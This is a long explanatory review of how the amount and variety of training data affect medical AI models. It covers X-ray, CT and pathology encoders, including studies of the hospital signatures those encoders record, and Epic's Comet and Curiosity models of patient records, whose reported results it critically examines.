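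Ilse and colleagues drew random subsets from one archive, so the mix of patients and machines was roughly the same at every size, and they measured the effect of volume with variety nearly constant. The Mayo results therefore support their call for larger datasets but not their call for more diverse ones, though that may also be right. Larger subsets do include more patients from small groups. A set of 30,000 images would include about 900 of Black patients, and the full set about 105,000. The researchers compared groups only for the open models and those trained on all the data, so it isn't known how performance for each group changed as the training set grew.

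Scores were about 3% lower for non-White patients than for White patients and 5% lower for outpatients than for inpatients. Ilse and colleagues attribute the gap for non-White patients to their smaller numbers and the gap for outpatients to more variable imaging and patients. Outpatients are probably healthier, and lower disease prevalence may also reduce their AUPRC. Having more images didn't always mean higher scores. Fujifilm machines supplied 38% of the images, the most of any manufacturer, but scores on them were 6% below those for the best manufacturer. The researchers suspect that they selected poorer versions of some Fujifilm images because files were wrongly labelled.

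Variety within one hospital can also create shortcuts. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained networks to detect pneumothorax, using 108,076 X-rays from two scanners at a Spanish hospital. Training on images from only one scanner lowered the AUROC considerably, perhaps partly because there were fewer images. But adding the second scanner led the networks to learn shortcuts, much as adding a second hospital did in the pneumonia studies.

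### More scans or more institutions

More data from one institution can keep improving a model's results elsewhere, as a study of head scans shows. In *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on 361,663 CT scans from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and compared it with versions trained on 10% and 30% of the scans. More scans improved results at NYU and on three outside datasets after further training on each dataset. On CQ500, the dataset from India, results changed little between 10% and 30%, then jumped when all the scans were used. Zhu and colleagues trained their encoder from scratch, so it had no earlier training on other hospitals' data to forget.

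Zhu and colleagues also tested the NYU classifiers, unchanged, on scans from hospitals not used in training. The classifiers ranked patients about as well there as at NYU. Further training on local data improved results at a Long Island hospital and on a collection from four institutions in the United States, Canada and Brazil. On the Indian dataset, which had only about 1,100 scans for local training, the unchanged classifiers did better. Zhu and colleagues call for several institutions to combine their data. Their results support collecting more scans, but they never varied the number of institutions, so their results don't show whether adding scans from other institutions would help more than adding the same number from NYU.

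Research on lung nodules has the same gap. *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, describes a model that estimates whether a nodule is cancerous. The model was as accurate when trained on 80% of its 16,077 training nodules as when trained on all of them, and the researchers tested it externally on Danish patients. Bogdan Obreja, who led the study, recommends spending money on more diverse scans instead of more scans of the same kind. That seems sensible, but the reported results concern only the amount of data. The nodules already came from 33 sites and 22 scanners, which may be why the last 20% didn't improve accuracy.

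A review of published models by Yu and colleagues, covered in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, found no significant effect of dataset size or number of institutions on external performance. But published models differ in many other ways, such as task and method, which could hide a real effect.

To separate the effects of quantity and variety, researchers have to hold the number of images fixed while varying their sources. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, and training on four sources worked about as well as training on the best single one. Rahman and colleagues made a smaller comparison in their 2026 glaucoma study. Besides pooling two datasets in full, they made a pool with only as many images as the smaller dataset had for training, about 340 to 450. Networks trained on this pool had an average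 AUROC of 0.712 on the third dataset, 0.010 higher than networks trained on one source.

That gain had a confidence interval from -0.004 to 0.025, so it could be due to chance. The effect also varied widely between the test datasets. Mixing sources raised the AUROC by 0.043 on one and 0.031 on another, but lowered it by 0.043 on the third. With three small datasets, the study can't show whether variety helps in general.

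A much larger experiment varied the number of people instead of hospitals. Schiffer, Bode and colleagues (*Samples, Sources, Space*, 2026) trained encoders on 450,000 microscope images of brain tissue, taken from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 18 brains. They also kept the amount of training the same, which Ilse and colleagues did not do across data sizes. Spreading the images over more brains did not detectably improve how well the encoders identified brain areas in people outside the training data. Yet the encoders did considerably better on brains they had been trained on, so differences between people clearly mattered. With a fixed total, each added brain leaves fewer images of the others, which may cancel the benefit of variety. Adding hospitals could have a different effect, because hospitals differ in equipment and labelling as well as in patients.

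Which cases a hospital adds may matter more than how many places they come from. *TAVO* (2026) describes a method that selects outside cases to suit a target hospital, and tests it on outlining tumours in brain and breast MRI scans. With 150 outside cases, selecting them this way scored 2.3 points higher than choosing them at random for brain tumours and 2.2 points higher for breast tumours, on an overlap scale from 0 to 100. At most of the selection sizes tested, adding only the selected cases also worked better than adding every available outside case.

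Developers may also be able to estimate a good mixture from small trial runs. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) fitted curves for six types of CT, MRI and PET data, including curves for how much training on one type helps with another. The curves correctly predicted results for a training budget left out of the fitting, and the mixture chosen using them produced encoders that worked better on later tasks. The same approach could in principle treat each hospital as a type of data, with a separate curve for how much its images help at each other hospital.

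## Pathology models trained on ever more slides

Mayo's 3.5 million X-rays came from one institution, whereas developers of pathology models have built encoders from as many as 3.1 million slides, some from hospitals around the world. A slide is a thin slice of tissue on glass. Pathologists examine it under a microscope, usually to diagnose cancer, and a scanner can turn it into a digital image. The encoders come from different developers and differ in much more than the amount of data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than Ilse's experiment on a single archive. But their slide counts vary more than fifty-fold, and researchers have directly measured how strongly each encoder records the hospital a slide came from.

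### From a glass slide to a prediction

A digital slide is too large for current hardware to process all at once. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the usual solution:

1. Software cuts the slide into small square tiles, often 224 pixels wide, and discards the empty background.
2. An encoder turns each tile into a list of numbers. It learns to do this by self-supervised training, which needs no diagnoses. Most recent pathology encoders use much the same student-and-teacher method as RAD-DINO.
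3. Developers freeze the encoder and train a small model that combines the numbers from all of a slide's tiles into one prediction, such as whether a tumour has a certain mutation.

An encoder can learn from a billion tiles because only the last step needs labelled slides, and a few hundred are often enough.

Self-supervised training also helps explain why encoders pick up traces of the hospital. Laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, but the dyes, procedures and scanners vary from one laboratory to another. Self-supervised training tends to make an encoder record whatever distinguishes one image from another, which can be a laboratory's particular shade of purple as well as the shape of a cell. The small model on top of the encoder can then use the hospital as a shortcut to its prediction, as models did with X-rays pooled from pairs of hospitals.

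### What more slides have bought

*HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) compares an encoder of the same name, built at the American company Caris Life Sciences, with several others. The table gives average scores on three sets of tests. EVA covers ten tasks, mostly classifying tiles. HEST measures how well predicted gene activity correlates with measured activity. The Patho-Bench column covers 39 predictions from whole slides, such as mutations and survival. Parameters are the adjustable weights in the network.

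| Encoder | Slides | Parameters | EVA | HEST | Patho-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.63 billion | 0.786 | 0.403 | 0.643 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 1.1 billion | 0.780 | 0.404 | 0.673 |
| H-Optimus-0 | over 500,000 | over 1 billion | 0.769 | 0.415 | 0.653 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.6–0.7 billion | 0.793 | 0.414 | 0.665 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 1.1 billion | 0.762 | 0.387 | 0.649 |
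| UNI | 100,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.760 | 0.387 | 0.655 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.741 | 0.366 | 0.633 |

UNI2 was trained on about six times as many slides as Phikon-v2 and does better than it on all three. Virchow2 was trained on nine times as many slides as UNI2 but does slightly worse than it on all three. On Patho-Bench, Virchow2 also scores below UNI, which was trained on 100,000 slides.

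Reviewers disagree about whether to call this a plateau. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* does, citing several studies in which more data or larger models stopped helping. Xiong, Chen and Sung (2025), in *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model*, see continuing gains "without yet reaching a clear plateau". They describe performance as growing logarithmically with model size and even more slowly with data. Under logarithmic growth, every tenfold increase adds the same amount, so each tenfold increase in data would add less than the last. Over the range that most developers can afford, the curve for data would look almost flat. The two reviews therefore disagree less about the results than their wording suggests.

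Some of the evidence for a plateau comes from encoders that matched or beat others trained on more slides. According to the 2025 review, RudolfV equalled Virchow, the predecessor of Virchow2, with about a tenth of its slides. Atlas, trained on 1.2 million slides, beat Virchow2 by an average of 1.1 percentage points over 21 public benchmarks. The reviewers attribute these results to a wider range of organs, stains and scanners. They also suggest that training methods designed for ordinary photographs may not work well for tissue, and that the benchmarks may be too narrow to show further progress. If the benchmarks are too narrow, more slides could be improving the models in ways the scores don't measure.

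Slide count is a poor guide to an encoder's performance, even when the counts differ more than a hundredfold. *Diversity Over Scale* (Bosch, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders including Midnight-12, trained on 12,000 slides, and Virchow, trained on 1.5 million. The two scored almost the same on the HEST benchmark (0.412 and 0.406). UNI, trained on 100,000 slides, beat both on all six outside collections in a test of predicting HER2 status, a property of breast tumours that affects treatment.

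### Neighbours from the same tissue or the same hospital

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, devised a way to measure how strongly an encoder records the hospital. They took 2,000 tiles from the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 others to which the encoder had given the most similar numbers. Their robustness index, totalled over all tiles, is

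R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of each tile's 50 neighbours shared its cancer type and 40 shared its centre, with some sharing both, the index would be 0.75, and the centre would matter more than the cancer type.

Of ten pathology foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2 and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Phikon-v2 scored lower than its predecessor, Phikon, despite training on nearly ten times as many slides (about 58,000 against 6,000). Its developers had also changed the network and the training method, so the extra slides may not explain the lower score.

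An encoder that assigned numbers at random would score about 1, because the chosen tiles are spread exactly as evenly across cancer types as across centres. The index measures whether the cancer-type or centre signal is stronger, not how well the encoder recognises tissue. A simple classifier working from the encoders' numbers identified the cancer type of 69% to 83% of tiles, and the centre of 93% to 99%. The encoders that did best on cancer type also tended to do best on centre, so de Jong and colleagues asked whether clues to the hospital were helping to identify the cancer.

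Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 encoders, 28 tissue classes and 34 centres. Their benchmark, PathoROB, has its own robustness index. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a tile's neighbours share its tissue class but come from a different centre. Its values are not comparable with de Jong's ratio. Li and colleagues give these PathoROB scores:

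| Encoder | Slides | Camelyon (breast) | TCGA (several organs) | Tolkach (oesophagus) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.645 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.814 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.630 |
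| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 | 0.598 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Without HERO, the models rank in the same order by average score as by slide count. The average score rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in slides. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, cites a correlation of 0.692 between training data size and robustness across Kömen's 20 encoders. Archive size is therefore much more clearly associated with a weaker hospital signature than with better scores on ordinary benchmarks. But larger archives probably also come from more hospitals and scanners, and their owners tend to build larger networks, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of slide count.

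### HERO and other ways to weaken the signature

Based on the trend among the other six encoders, one trained on 575,000 slides would average about 0.74. HERO, which was trained on that many, scored 0.892, even though all of its slides came from one laboratory.

Li and colleagues wanted to keep common kinds of tissue from dominating the training. Slides of the female genital tract, for example, made up 7% of their archive but 27% of its tiles, because the sections are large. They sorted 1.1 billion tiles into 10,000 groups by appearance, then capped the number taken from each group so that 500 million remained. During training they also varied the strength of each dye at random to imitate differences between laboratories. A last stage of training preserved fine detail within tiles.

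Li and colleagues tested only that last stage separately. It raised the PathoROB average from 0.881 to 0.892, so HERO had most of its lead before that stage. The lead could come from the capped groups, the artificial dye changes, the archive itself or some combination, and they say they lacked the computing resources to test the archive and the caps separately. One laboratory can also handle tissue from many hospitals, so the slides may be more varied than their single source suggests.

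Staining remains a problem even for HERO. In the PLISM test, researchers scan the same piece of tissue on different machines or stain it by different procedures, then check whether an encoder can match the two versions of each tile. HERO placed the right tile among the ten nearest 79% of the time when only the scanner changed, 42% when only the stain changed, and 28% when both changed. For H-Optimus-0, the runner-up, the figures were 74%, 33% and 17%.

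Developers can also weaken the signature in existing encoders. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method of further training that raised the average PathoROB index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. On the trend above, an equal gain would go with roughly five times as many slides. Scores on ordinary benchmarks also improved, so weakening the signature did not require removing useful information about tissue.

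### Language models and larger encoders

In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) tested encoders on sets of three tiles: a reference, a tile of the same kind of tissue from a different institution, and a tile of different tissue from the reference's own institution. The encoder has to pick which of the other two tiles is biologically closer to the reference, so guessing would be right half the time.

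They gave the same task to multimodal language models, general-purpose systems that accept text and images. The table shows the share of correct choices for four pathology encoders and three language models.

| Model | Camelyon16 | TCGA | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 63% | 44% | 57% |
| UNI2 | 61% | 31% | 56% |
| Midnight | 64% | 36% | 48% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 40% | 18% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5 | 68% | 59% | 57% |
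| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 | 56% | 53% | 56% |

On TCGA, H-Optimus-0 was right only 18% of the time. In the other cases, it placed the wrong tissue from the same institution closer. The language models have a clear advantage on TCGA but almost none on BEETLE, and on Camelyon16 Gemma 3 did worse than three of the four encoders.

The language models were not better at recognising tissue in general. When all three tiles came from the same slide, the pathology encoders did best, with Virchow2 right 73.5% of the time. On another dataset, where the matching tile came from a different slide, every model of both kinds scored below 50%. The language models also had instructions to ignore staining, which a frozen encoder cannot take. Without those instructions, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70.5% to 66.8% on Camelyon16, still above the best pathology encoder's 64.0%.

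Zhang and colleagues report that encoders trained on over 100 million tiles did about as well across institutions and slides as those trained on far fewer. They suspect the problem is the training objective rather than a shortage of data. Their evidence is suggestive at most, because they tested only five pathology encoders, which also differ in design. And Virchow2, which was trained on by far the most slides of the four in the table, came first or a close second among them on every dataset. That fits the PathoROB trend better than the idea that scale makes no difference.

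The training objective doesn't seem to determine how tightly an encoder's numbers group slides by centre, either. The encoders PLIP and KEEP both learned from images paired with text, but when *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured this grouping, PLIP had the highest score of the encoders tested, 0.686, and KEEP the lowest, 0.028.

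Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, looked at network size instead. They tested twelve pathology encoders on images altered in eleven ways, including noise, blur and stain changes. For each kind of alteration, their software searched for the most damaging version within a set limit. Robustness improved modestly from small to medium-sized encoders and levelled off at around 300 to 600 million parameters. Encoders with more than a billion parameters did no better and sometimes did worse.

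Yajnik and colleagues also simulated a move to an unfamiliar hospital. They grouped tiles by appearance, trained a classifier on some groups and tested it on a held-out group. The average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.23 lower than with a random split, depending on the dataset. The largest drop is partly an artefact, because the random split in that dataset puts tiles from the same patients in both the training and test sets, which inflates the random-split score. The held-out groups also may not resemble any real hospital.

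Phikon-v2 was among the best encoders on altered images but had the lowest PathoROB score in Li's comparison. An encoder can apparently perform well despite noise or a changed tint and still group tiles by hospital. Developers who call an encoder robust should therefore say which kind of robustness they measured.

### Parameters, tiles, slides and centres

A "larger" pathology model can have more parameters, more training images or data from more hospitals. Developers have come closest to isolating the effect of parameters. Virchow2G is a version of Virchow2 with 1.9 billion parameters instead of 0.63 billion, trained on the same archive of 3.1 million slides. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* reports that it performed better. Yajnik's plateau is weaker evidence about parameters because the encoders compared were trained on different data.

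Even the number of images is ambiguous, because developers can count slides or tiles. Cutting more tiles from each slide adds data but no new patients, stains or scanners. Li and colleagues cite a report that variety across slides matters more than the number of tiles per slide. In that report, *Diversity Over Scale*, Bosch and colleagues describe an encoder called Athena. They took about 410 tiles from each of roughly 282,000 slides, or 115 million tiles in all. The slides came from 24 countries, and the developers took extra tiles from countries with few slides.

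Athena came close to the best encoders and beat Virchow, which was trained on 2 billion tiles, on most tests. Bosch and colleagues conclude that diversity across slides drives learning. But Virchow also had five times as many slides as Athena, so the comparison can't show whether the number of slides matters more than the number of tiles. They also didn't train a second Athena with more tiles per slide, or with the same number of tiles from fewer slides. They acknowledge that they had no measure of diversity and don't know which kind of diversity matters.

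UNI is a better comparison because it was trained on nearly as many tiles as Athena, 100 million, from about a third as many slides. If the number of slides mattered most, Athena should have done clearly better, but the results were mixed. Athena scored higher on HEST, at 0.417 against 0.391, though scores vary so much between HEST's tasks that the ranking may mean little. In a test of a genetic marker in bowel cancer, Bosch and colleagues write that Athena outperformed UNI on all three outside collections, but their table shows UNI slightly ahead on each. UNI was trained on each tile several times and Athena on each about once, which may have helped UNI, but Athena's network had more than three times as many parameters.

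None of this rules out a benefit from variety, though the Athena results don't show how large it is. Chen, Vogt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* that the size, diversity and balance of the training data all have a significant influence. The same reasoning is behind HERO's capped groups.

The number of centres matters most for how a model will do at an unseen hospital, and it is the hardest figure to find. Xu, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) report in *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* that Prov-GigaPath's slides came from an American health network with 28 cancer centres. HERO's slides came from one laboratory, yet it averaged 0.892 on PathoROB, against 0.630 for Prov-GigaPath. This shows that the number of centres is not enough to predict robustness, but not that extra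 centres are useless, because HERO also had more than three times as many slides and a different training method.

Nobody appears to have trained the same pathology encoder on a fixed number of slides while increasing the number of hospitals they came from. The Phikon study came close by comparing training on colon cancer with training on many cancers, but that comparison varied the tissue. Schiffer's experiment spread a fixed number of brain images over more people and found no detectable improvement on images from new people. Hospitals differ in dyes and scanners as well as patients, so adding hospitals could give a different result.

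### From hospital signatures to wrong diagnoses

An encoder can record which hospital a slide came from without causing wrong diagnoses, because the small model on top might learn to ignore that information. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the errors of a classifier that assigns each tile the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. They looked at breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre made no difference, a neighbour with the wrong cancer type would come from the tile's own centre one time in five. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours came from the same centre.

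A classifier that can weight some of the encoder's numbers more than others might avoid this. But the tiles that such a classifier got wrong were often the same ones that had been misclassified on the basis of their neighbours, which suggests that it was affected too. De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can remove the signature completely afterwards, because hospitals also differ in their patients, so removing every trace of the hospital could remove some information about disease.

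Kömen and colleagues report that a strong hospital signature can cause major diagnostic errors. More robust encoders made these errors considerably less likely, as did corrections to existing encoders, including adjusting the colours of the images and the numbers the encoder outputs. Some risk remained. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, even combining the two adjustments did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

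These results make it likely that the signature does harm, but a better robustness score doesn't guarantee better diagnoses at a new hospital. Virchow scored higher than UNI on de Jong's index, 0.93 against 0.88. But when Bosch and colleagues trained classifiers on both encoders and tested them on slides from outside collections, UNI did better on all nine, three for the bowel cancer marker and six for HER2 status. On one of the HER2 collections, the AUROC was 0.809 with UNI and 0.599 with Virchow. The difference in the index is small and this is only one pair of encoders, so the index may still distinguish very robust encoders from very weak ones, but it can't replace testing the finished classifier at an unseen hospital. Li and colleagues say the field still lacks a benchmark that measures robustness on whole slides, for real clinical predictions, across institutions.

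## Epic's model of 118 million patient records

Developers of pathology encoders often don't say how many hospitals their slides came from, but the number is known for the largest models of health records. Epic, the American health records vendor, runs a shared database called Cosmos, to which 310 health systems contribute. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used Cosmos to train Comet, a family of models that simulate a patient's future medical history. Comet is a good place to look for evidence that pooling data from enough hospitals makes a model work everywhere.

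Cosmos covers more than 300 million patients in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, and merges each patient's records from different health systems into one. Waxler and colleagues kept the records of 118 million adults who had at least two face-to-face visits within two years. These records contain 115 billion medical events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions and procedures. The researchers left out doctors' notes, images and vital signs.

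### Turning a record into tokens

Comet works like a language model, but its 7,105 tokens represent medical events instead of pieces of words. Each record begins with the patient's sex, race and age group, followed by the events in chronological order. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile of the value. A drug takes three, one for each part of its international code. For example, low-dose aspirin, whose code is B01AC06, becomes B01, AC and 06. The codes for other drugs against blood clots also start with B01, so the model can apply what it learns about one of these drugs to the rest.

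Other tokens mark the start and end of a visit, the department, and the time between events. The 115 billion events make 151 billion tokens. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a record and adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more likely.

No token identifies the hospital, but the model might still infer it from local habits, such as which tests doctors order or how precisely they code a diagnosis, much as Shen's classifier could tell intensive care units apart.

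### From simulated futures to a risk

To estimate a patient's risk, the researchers give Comet the record so far and let it generate between 20 and 80 possible futures, depending on the task. They then count how many contain the event in question:

risk = futures with the event / (futures with the event + futures that reach the end of the period without it)

Suppose Comet generates 60 futures to estimate the risk of a heart attack within two years. Six contain a heart attack, 44 reach two years without one, and ten hit the length limit before two years have passed. The formula excludes those ten and gives a risk of 6/50, or 12%. The risk would be 10% if none of the ten went on to include a heart attack within the two years, and 27% if all of them did. The researchers reduce this problem by extending unfinished futures, but some remain unfinished. Futures with many medical events are more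 likely to be among them, so the problem is probably worst for the sickest patients.

Comet also has difficulty ranking patients by their risk of a rare disease, because with 60 simulated futures the smallest risk above zero it can report is about 1.7%. If one patient has a true risk of 0.3% and another has a true risk of 0.9%, then even with perfectly realistic simulations, the first patient's futures will all be free of the disease 84% of the time and the second's 58% of the time. Nearly half the time, both patients get a risk of zero and the model cannot rank them. Waxler and colleagues found that generating more futures improved results, especially for first diagnoses of a disease, where fewer than 1.5% of patients had the outcome.

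In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah object to treating these counts as risks. They point out that if 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, that figure describes the simulator and not necessarily the patient, so developers have to check it against real outcomes. Waxler and colleagues checked Comet's predictions of how many visits patients make in a year and found them well calibrated on average across the network. That average could hide large errors at individual hospitals, like those Johnson and colleagues found in intensive care.

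### Scaling laws for health records

Before training the final models, Waxler and colleagues tried to work out how large a model should be for a given amount of computation. They chose four computing budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. A small model can process many tokens within a fixed budget and a large one only a few, so the best size lies somewhere in between. The researchers found it by fitting a parabola to the results for each budget. The best model size N and number of training tokens D then grew with computation C as

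N = A·C^0.520 and D = B·C^0.512

where A and B are constants. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore make the model about 3.3 times as large and train it on about 3.3 times as many tokens. The exponents are close to those for ordinary text, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters was much higher, at about 1,000 to one.

The largest model, Comet-L, has a billion parameters and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The training set has only 136 billion tokens, so the model went through the same records more than twelve times on average. "Training tokens" in these formulas therefore means the amount of training, not the number of patients. The researchers never compared a model trained on 10 million patients with one trained on 106 million, and they never varied the number of health systems. Their scaling laws describe how to use computing power on a large pool of records,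 but don't measure how much the model gained from the pool's size.

Lower training loss, meaning better prediction of the next token, went with better clinical scores. Waxler and colleagues tested the three Comet models, and earlier versions saved during training, on three kinds of task: complications of diabetes, readmission, and the events of a single visit. As the loss fell, scores generally followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then faster, then slowly again, and most scores had not levelled off. The test patients were new to the model, so memorising training records cannot explain these gains.

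Performance on some other tasks improved little or not at all. In predicting a first heart attack within two years, the smallest model (62 million parameters) had an AUROC of 0.802 and the largest had 0.801.

### Comet against models built for one task

Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models trained separately for each task on up to 5 million patient histories from the same training data. Most of these models simply counted how often each token appeared in a record and ignored the order. The study covers 78 tasks, and the table shows the 62 scored by AUROC. The examples give Comet-L's score first and the best task-specific model's score second.

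| Kind of task | Tasks | Comet-L ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | 14 | 10 | Kidney disease worsening from stage 2 to 3 within a year: 0.762, 0.710 |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | 10 | 4, and 2 ties | Stroke within three years: 0.840, 0.867 |
| Outcomes in hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) | 8 | 0 | Heart attack within a year: 0.809, 0.855 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 5 | 4 | Worsening heart failure: 0.827, 0.788 |
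| First diagnosis within two years | 6 | 1 | Dementia: 0.921, 0.933 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 18 | Pancreatic cancer: 0.818, 0.481 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 1 | 0.770, 0.717 |

Comet-L did better than the task-specific models on 38 of the 62 tasks. But 18 of those wins came from telling similar diseases apart, where the task-specific models did about as well as guessing. They were trained to pick out a disease among patients with all sorts of conditions, then tested on separating, for example, pancreatic cancer from other diseases of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. Waxler and colleagues defend this test as closer to real use, but a model trained to make that distinction would have been a stronger comparison. On the other 44 tasks, Comet-L was ahead on 20, tied on two and behind on 22.

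AUROC may understate Comet's performance on first diagnoses, because so many patients tie at zero. On AUPRC, which depends more on the patients ranked highest, Comet-L beat the task-specific models on all six of those tasks. Ties are less likely to explain why Comet did worse on hyperlipidaemia, where the outcomes were more common. Waxler and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

Results on the remaining measures were also mixed. Comet-L's predictions of length of hospital stay were off by 2.85 days on average, compared with 3.34 for the best task-specific model. The task-specific models predicted cholesterol and blood sugar test values more accurately.

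A general model that roughly matches dozens of specialised ones is useful because a hospital doesn't have to build and maintain each of them. But Comet and the specialised models were all trained on Cosmos, so the comparison doesn't show whether a hospital would do better with Comet than with a model trained on its own patients.

### New patients from the same health systems

The researchers randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and 10% to testing without regard to health system, so patients from the same system generally appear in both sets. Every Comet score therefore comes from an internal test and doesn't measure performance at an unseen hospital, however many hospitals contributed data. The training and test records also cover the same years, 2012 to 2025, and Waxler and colleagues leave testing on later years to future work.

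This matters less for hospitals that already belong to Cosmos. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only people at member organisations have access, so Comet's first users will mostly be at places that supplied training data. For them, it is appropriate to test the model on new patients from the same health systems. However, Waxler and colleagues report only averages over all members, not results for individual health systems.

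Comet's tokens include 113 types of visit and 299 department specialties. A hospital that joins later or uses another vendor's software would have to translate its records before using Comet if its categories differ, and any translation errors would add to the distribution shift.

Epic could measure how much performance drops at unseen hospitals by training on, say, 280 health systems and testing on the other 30. Merged records complicate this, because about 42% of the patients have data from at least two organisations. The researchers would have to remove the held-out systems' entries from the histories of patients who also went elsewhere, which is tedious but possible. Few other databases have enough hospitals to show how performance at an unseen hospital changes as the training pool grows from ten health systems to a hundred or more.

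Waxler and colleagues also list performance and calibration within subpopulations as future work. An appendix plots Comet-L's AUROC by demographic group, but it covers only five tasks and does not show calibration by group.

### Curiosity, Comet's successor

In February 2026, Epic opened its models to researchers at Cosmos organisations under the name Curiosity. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with 4.3 billion parameters. Its dataset covers 191 million patients, including 49 million children, and contains 321 billion tokens. The team added vital signs, deaths and details of drug doses, and divided laboratory results into 30 levels instead of ten.

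They also repeated the scaling study. The exponents hardly changed, at 0.52 for model size and 0.50 for tokens, but the best ratio fell from about 1,000 tokens per parameter to about 75. At the old ratio, a model of this size would have needed more than 4 trillion tokens, or about 15 passes through the new training records. At the new ratio, it needed about one pass, although the researchers then trained it for roughly another pass and a half on longer stretches of each record. They attribute the lower ratio to better training settings and better shuffling of the data. The tokens also changed, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. The earlier figure probably resulted largely from how Epic trained its models, so other developers shouldn't assume that health records require that much data.

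On adults, the new model mostly did slightly better than its billion-parameter predecessor. Its AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.799 for readmission and changed by between -1.7% and +1.9% for first diagnoses. It improved most at predicting laboratory values, where the average error fell by 18% to 46%. Nagarathnam and colleagues say they cannot separate the causes, but dividing laboratory results into finer levels would help with this task in particular. If that explains the gains, recording each patient in more detail helped more than adding 73 million patients.

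The results for children show how performance varies with age:

| Age group | Readmission within 30 days | Sickle cell crisis within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 28 days | 0.718 | not tested |
| 28 days to 12 months | 0.788 | not tested |
| 13 to 23 months | 0.818 | not tested |
| 2 to 5 years | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| 6 to 11 years | 0.843 | 0.820 |
| 12 to 17 years | 0.841 | 0.829 |
| Adults | 0.799 | 0.915 |

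The model's AUROC for readmission is lowest for newborns, even though the dataset has 12.5 million of them, more than any other group of children. This is probably because newborns have almost no medical history to predict from, and adding more newborns would not change that. Children with sickle cell disease do have medical histories, but the model still ranks their risk of a crisis less accurately than adults'.

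Nagarathnam and colleagues again split the data by patient, so these are also internal tests. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* (2026), an evaluation by other researchers, is internal too. It tested Curiosity on 3,000 adults sent home from emergency departments after visits for abdominal pain. Curiosity's AUROC for predicting which of them would return within 30 days and be admitted was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a task-specific method based on decision trees. The evaluators excluded patients who were in the training set, but their sample came from Cosmos and from 2022, a year the training data also cover.

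Bedi and colleagues listed five checks that such models should pass, including testing on fundamentally different populations without retraining. Shah is also one of the researchers behind the new Curiosity model, and their paper similarly calls for validation in new settings, local calibration and results by subgroup.

### Records from Taiwan and the United States

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used data from far fewer patients than Epic's model but tested its models on more than one health system. The team combined insurance records of over 3 million people in Taiwan with records of about 2 million Americans, and trained the EHR-FM models, which have up to 2.4 billion parameters.

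The United States and Taiwan use different medical codes. Paracetamol has one drug code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in the Taiwanese data. Without a translation, the model would treat these codes as unrelated drugs. The researchers used official conversion tables where they existed and a language model to match many of the remaining codes.

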